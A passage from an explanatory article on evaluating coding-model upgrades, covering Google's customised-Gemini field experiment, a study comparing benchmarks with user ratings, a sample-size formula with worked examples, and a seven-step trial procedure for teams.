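The largest example comes from Google. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a version that Google had trained further on its own code and development records. For seven working days in September 2025, 29,000 developers got one version or the other without being told which.

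| | Relative change with the customised model |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | +5% |
| Google's internal software engineering tasks | +5% |
| Iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Time per turn | −8.9% |
| Lines of code accepted | +4.5% |
| Accepted code still present at submission | +16.8% |
| Changes submitted with the agent's help | +11% to +14% |

A small benchmark gain came with much larger gains in use, the reverse of what Hua found. This is probably because the customised model had information about Google's internal libraries. Developers with the standard model needed many more turns to get internal build rules right. SWE-bench doesn't test knowledge of such internal details, and even Google's own benchmark understated the difference between the models.

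The last row counts only changes made with the agent, so developers may have used the agent for a larger share of the same work without finishing more overall. The paper also gives no intervals. The experiment wasn't fully blind in practice, because some people with the standard model noticed a drop in quality and looked for ways to get the customised one back. If they succeeded, the true difference was larger than the measured one.

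Chen and colleagues assigned a model to each conversation rather than to each person. Their study, which also tested other design choices, covered more than 36,000 sessions. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated it 7.8% lower, so the benchmarks did not predict which model users preferred. Ratings don't measure output, however. In METR's 2025 trial, developers felt faster while working more slowly.

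Only about 5% of those sessions had a rating, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the missing ones. They report that this narrowed their intervals by 40% on average. That reduction seems too large, because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, and the standard formula gives a reduction of about 4% for predictions that weak. The model may have been trained on some of the same ratings it was later used with, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

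A vendor can't easily game an experiment that other people run on their own work, but those people can still mislead themselves by measuring ten things and reporting only the best one, or by stopping as soon as the result looks good.

### How many tasks does a comparison need?

A common rule for the number of tasks in each group is

*n* = 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. It gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. Task times are very uneven, so it is better to work with their natural logarithms, on which a difference of 0.2 is roughly a 20% change. Assume a spread of 0.8, which means that about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. To detect a 20% change, each group then needs 16 × 0.8²/0.2² = 256 tasks.

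| Change in task time | δ | Tasks per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot | 0.59 | 30 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 256 |
| 8%, one year of progress in Merali's office study | 0.08 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 4,096 |

Ten developers who each finish three tasks a day would need 17 working days to complete enough tasks for both groups to detect a 20% change. Detecting a 5% change would take 273 working days, more than a year. Hua's data include five upgrades in about half a year, so the new model would be out of date long before the team finished the test. Most teams can't measure an ordinary single upgrade this way, but they can detect a very large gain or a serious loss, or compare models several versions apart.

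A result of "no significant difference" from a small trial is therefore only weak evidence that the new model has no effect on task time. With 256 tasks per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 in each direction on the natural log scale, so a measured change of zero would still be compatible with tasks taking 13% less time.

Teams can get a more precise estimate from the same number of tasks. If developers predict how long each task will take, and their predictions explain half of the variation, the team needs half as many tasks. Randomly assigning a model to each task instead of each person also helps, because it keeps lasting differences between developers from adding noise. If each person does 30 tasks with a single model and a fifth of the variation comes from differences between people, the team needs 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8 times as many tasks. Google could assign models by person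 because it had 29,000 people.

### A trial that a team can run

Before switching models, a team could combine a small offline test with a few weeks of random assignment:

1. Decide how large a gain would justify the switch. Choose one main measure, such as human minutes per accepted change, and use the formula to set the number of tasks before starting.
2. Collect about 30 recent changes that reflect the team's usual mix of work, with the original requests, including the vague ones. Restore the project to its earlier state and remove the later history.
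3. Run both models three times on each request, with the effort setting that developers will actually use. Keep the harness version fixed, because *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that updates to the Qwen Code harness changed the quality of results while the model stayed the same.
4. Ask a colleague to review a sample of the results mixed with human changes, without saying who wrote what. If the new model is clearly worse, stop here.
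5. For live work, have the developer write down each task and its expected length, then let a script pick the model and hide its name if possible. Count the task under that model even if the developer switches partway, or the hardest tasks will drift toward the model that people trust more.
6. Record human minutes, corrections, waiting time, cost and whether the team accepted the change. METR's *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline* can estimate the active minutes from session logs. Check a month later how much of the code remains.
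7. Calculate the difference with its interval. If the interval includes both zero and the gain that would justify switching, the trial hasn't settled the question. The team can then choose the cheaper or faster model for routine work and try the other one on tasks where it fails.
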